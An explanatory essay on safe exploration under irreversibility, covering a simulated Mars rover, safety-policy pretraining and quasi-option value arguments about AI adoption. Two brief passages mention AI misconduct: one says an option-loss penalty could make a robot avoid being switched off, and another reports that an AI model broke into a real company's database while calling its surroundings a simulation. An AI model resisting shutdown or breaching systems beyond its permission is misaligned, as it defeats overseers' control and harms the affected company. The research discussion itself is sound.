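The learner needs a single return plan that probably works in whichever world turns out to be real, not just the knowledge that a way back exists. Suppose a hiker drops into a cave and knows that exactly one of two tunnels leads out, while the other ends in a pit. A way back certainly exists, but the hiker has only a 50 percent chance of choosing it. Checking exactly whether a plan is reliable enough can take impractically long, so the algorithm uses a stricter test that is quicker to compute but wrongly rejects some safe plans.

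Moldovan and Abbeel tried this on a simulated rover, using real height measurements for 2 square kilometers of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. With an ordinary exploration method, it was trapped this way almost at once. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain each version removed in 15,000 steps.

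| Required chance of getting back | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98 percent | 7,680 |
| 90 percent | 12,660 |
| 70 percent | 35,975 |

Some caution helped the rover learn more, because a rover that gets stuck can't keep exploring. But among the cautious versions, the ones that accepted more risk learned more, and a rover that had to be certain of returning couldn't explore at all. Even with a 98 percent chance of returning from each trip, a rover would have only about a 36 percent chance of returning from all of 50 trips, assuming the risks were independent.

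*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a rover that infers which places are safe from measurements taken nearby. In a simulation on Martian terrain, a version that checked only for safety soon reached a spot it could not safely leave. A version that checked only for a way back wrongly classified every place as reachable. The version that checked both explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach.

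The learner can also work out for itself which changes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that uses the order of events. If vases are seen whole before they are broken but never afterward, the learner can infer that breaking a vase is irreversible. It can learn this safely from recordings of other people's accidents, but this still requires those accidents to have happened.

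Designers can subtract points when a robot's action removes options. If a cleaning robot gains 2 points by taking a shortcut that would break a vase, a penalty of 5 points makes it go around. Deciding which options count is the hard part. Cooking an egg is irreversible too, so a robot that avoided every permanent change could not cook one. A penalty for losing its own options would also give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off.

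### Learning to be safe first

A learner can also practice avoiding disaster before it takes on other tasks. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) first trains an agent to estimate its chance of future failure, then uses those estimates to restrict what it does while it learns a new task. The agent has to try unsafe actions in the first phase to learn to recognize them.

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) use two separate policies. The first learns only to stay safe, in a simulator that can reset it to any situation. The second then learns to reach various goals. At every step, the system estimates whether the safety policy could still rescue it, and hands control to that policy if the risk is too high. The researchers compare this to hikers, who can explore new terrain because they already know how to avoid falling.

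The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone and on a cart balancing a pole, where doing nothing also leads to failure. In the worst runs, the drone made 7 mistakes in a million steps and the cart made 27 in half a million, and some runs had none. But the cart reached only about 70 percent of its goals, compared with 98 percent for an ordinary learner that made far more mistakes. When the researchers made the cart more cautious, it made no mistakes but reached very few goals.

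The number of mistakes depended heavily on the earlier practice. One of the cart's safety policies led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. Every time the cart failed, the safety policy had taken over, but too late. The policy had probably had too little practice in those situations. This method still relies on trial and error but moves the errors to a setting with resets, so its safety depends on how well that setting prepares the learner for the real world.

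### The value of waiting

Instead of acting cautiously, a learner can sometimes wait until it knows more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Development can't be undone, so preserving the area has an extra value, called quasi-option value, which comes from being able to use what people learn in the meantime to decide whether to develop it later.

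Suppose a project has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 percent chance of losing 100. Going ahead now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Suppose instead that waiting a year reduces the gain to 9 but reveals which case is real. People can then go ahead only if the project is safe, so waiting is worth

0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.55

Waiting is still the better choice unless it reduces the gain by more than about 5.3. This holds even for people who don't mind risk, because the calculation uses only averages.

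The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, names three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The last one is easy to take for granted. As Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out, Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can discover the danger only by going ahead, a year's wait leaves them with the same gamble and a smaller prize:

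0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55

That is worse than going ahead at once.

Economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI partly for this reason. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time and conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better, because people discover problems sooner and can respond to them. This is a good argument for harms that people can repair, but it doesn't work for a harm that leaves nobody to respond.

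### What changes at the scale of a civilization

A porter can advise a robot about streams because porters have crossed many streams, and some have seen people drown. No mentor can draw on similar experience of a civilization's permanent collapse, because no one has lived through one. Kosoy's advisor has to avoid every trap, but people can't check that an advisor will do this in situations no one has faced.

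Plaut and colleagues' guarantee has a related weakness. It compares the learner only with its mentor, so if the mentor would unknowingly take a step that ends civilization, a learner that takes the same step has zero regret.

An agent may also fail to ask for help because a new situation resembles a familiar one. The designers of Castle Bravo had tested a hydrogen bomb before and could naturally have regarded the new one as a familiar kind of device. Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database while describing its surroundings as a simulation. An agent that asks only when it recognizes something unfamiliar wouldn't have asked in either case.

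A learner that relies on returning home needs home to stay safe in the meantime, and one that relies on asking for help needs time to get an answer. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that radio signals between Earth and a Mars rover could take 16.6 minutes. A rover can usually stop and wait that long, but a cart balancing a pole can't. A civilization in a fast-moving pandemic may be more like the cart, because withholding a risky treatment is also irreversible.

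The methods can still be useful despite these problems. A mentor can give good advice about a situation they have never been in if a reliable theory covers it. For example, the physicists who showed that a nuclear bomb was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere had never seen air burn. When no theory is good enough, an advisor can stick to well-tried actions, and Kosoy's learner would then do the same. But this would rule out anything that no human advisor would do, which might include much of what people want from advanced AI.

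Simulations let people make fatal mistakes and start again, as Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' learners did. Simulation works best for things like drones, whose physics people understand well. Evans doubts that it is enough for AI that works with people, because human behavior is hard to simulate, and a whole society would presumably be harder.

Small trials can reveal some harms before a technology spreads. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that AI may have consequences that are hard to reverse, and recommends small experiments that could expose them while people can still limit the damage. If the project in the example could run for a year at 1 percent of full size, the trial would put only 1 point at risk instead of 100. People would get nearly all the benefit of waiting, even though they can get the information only by acting.

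This requires a danger that also shows up at small scale, and a trial that rarely misses it. Suppose the possible loss is 10,000 instead of 100, and people go ahead whenever the trial finds nothing wrong. If the trial misses the danger one time in 100, the plan is still worth

0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3.55

If a trial misses a danger one time in 50, the plan is worth −1.45, and people would do better to abandon the project. But they can only measure how often a trial misses by testing it on dangers they already know about.
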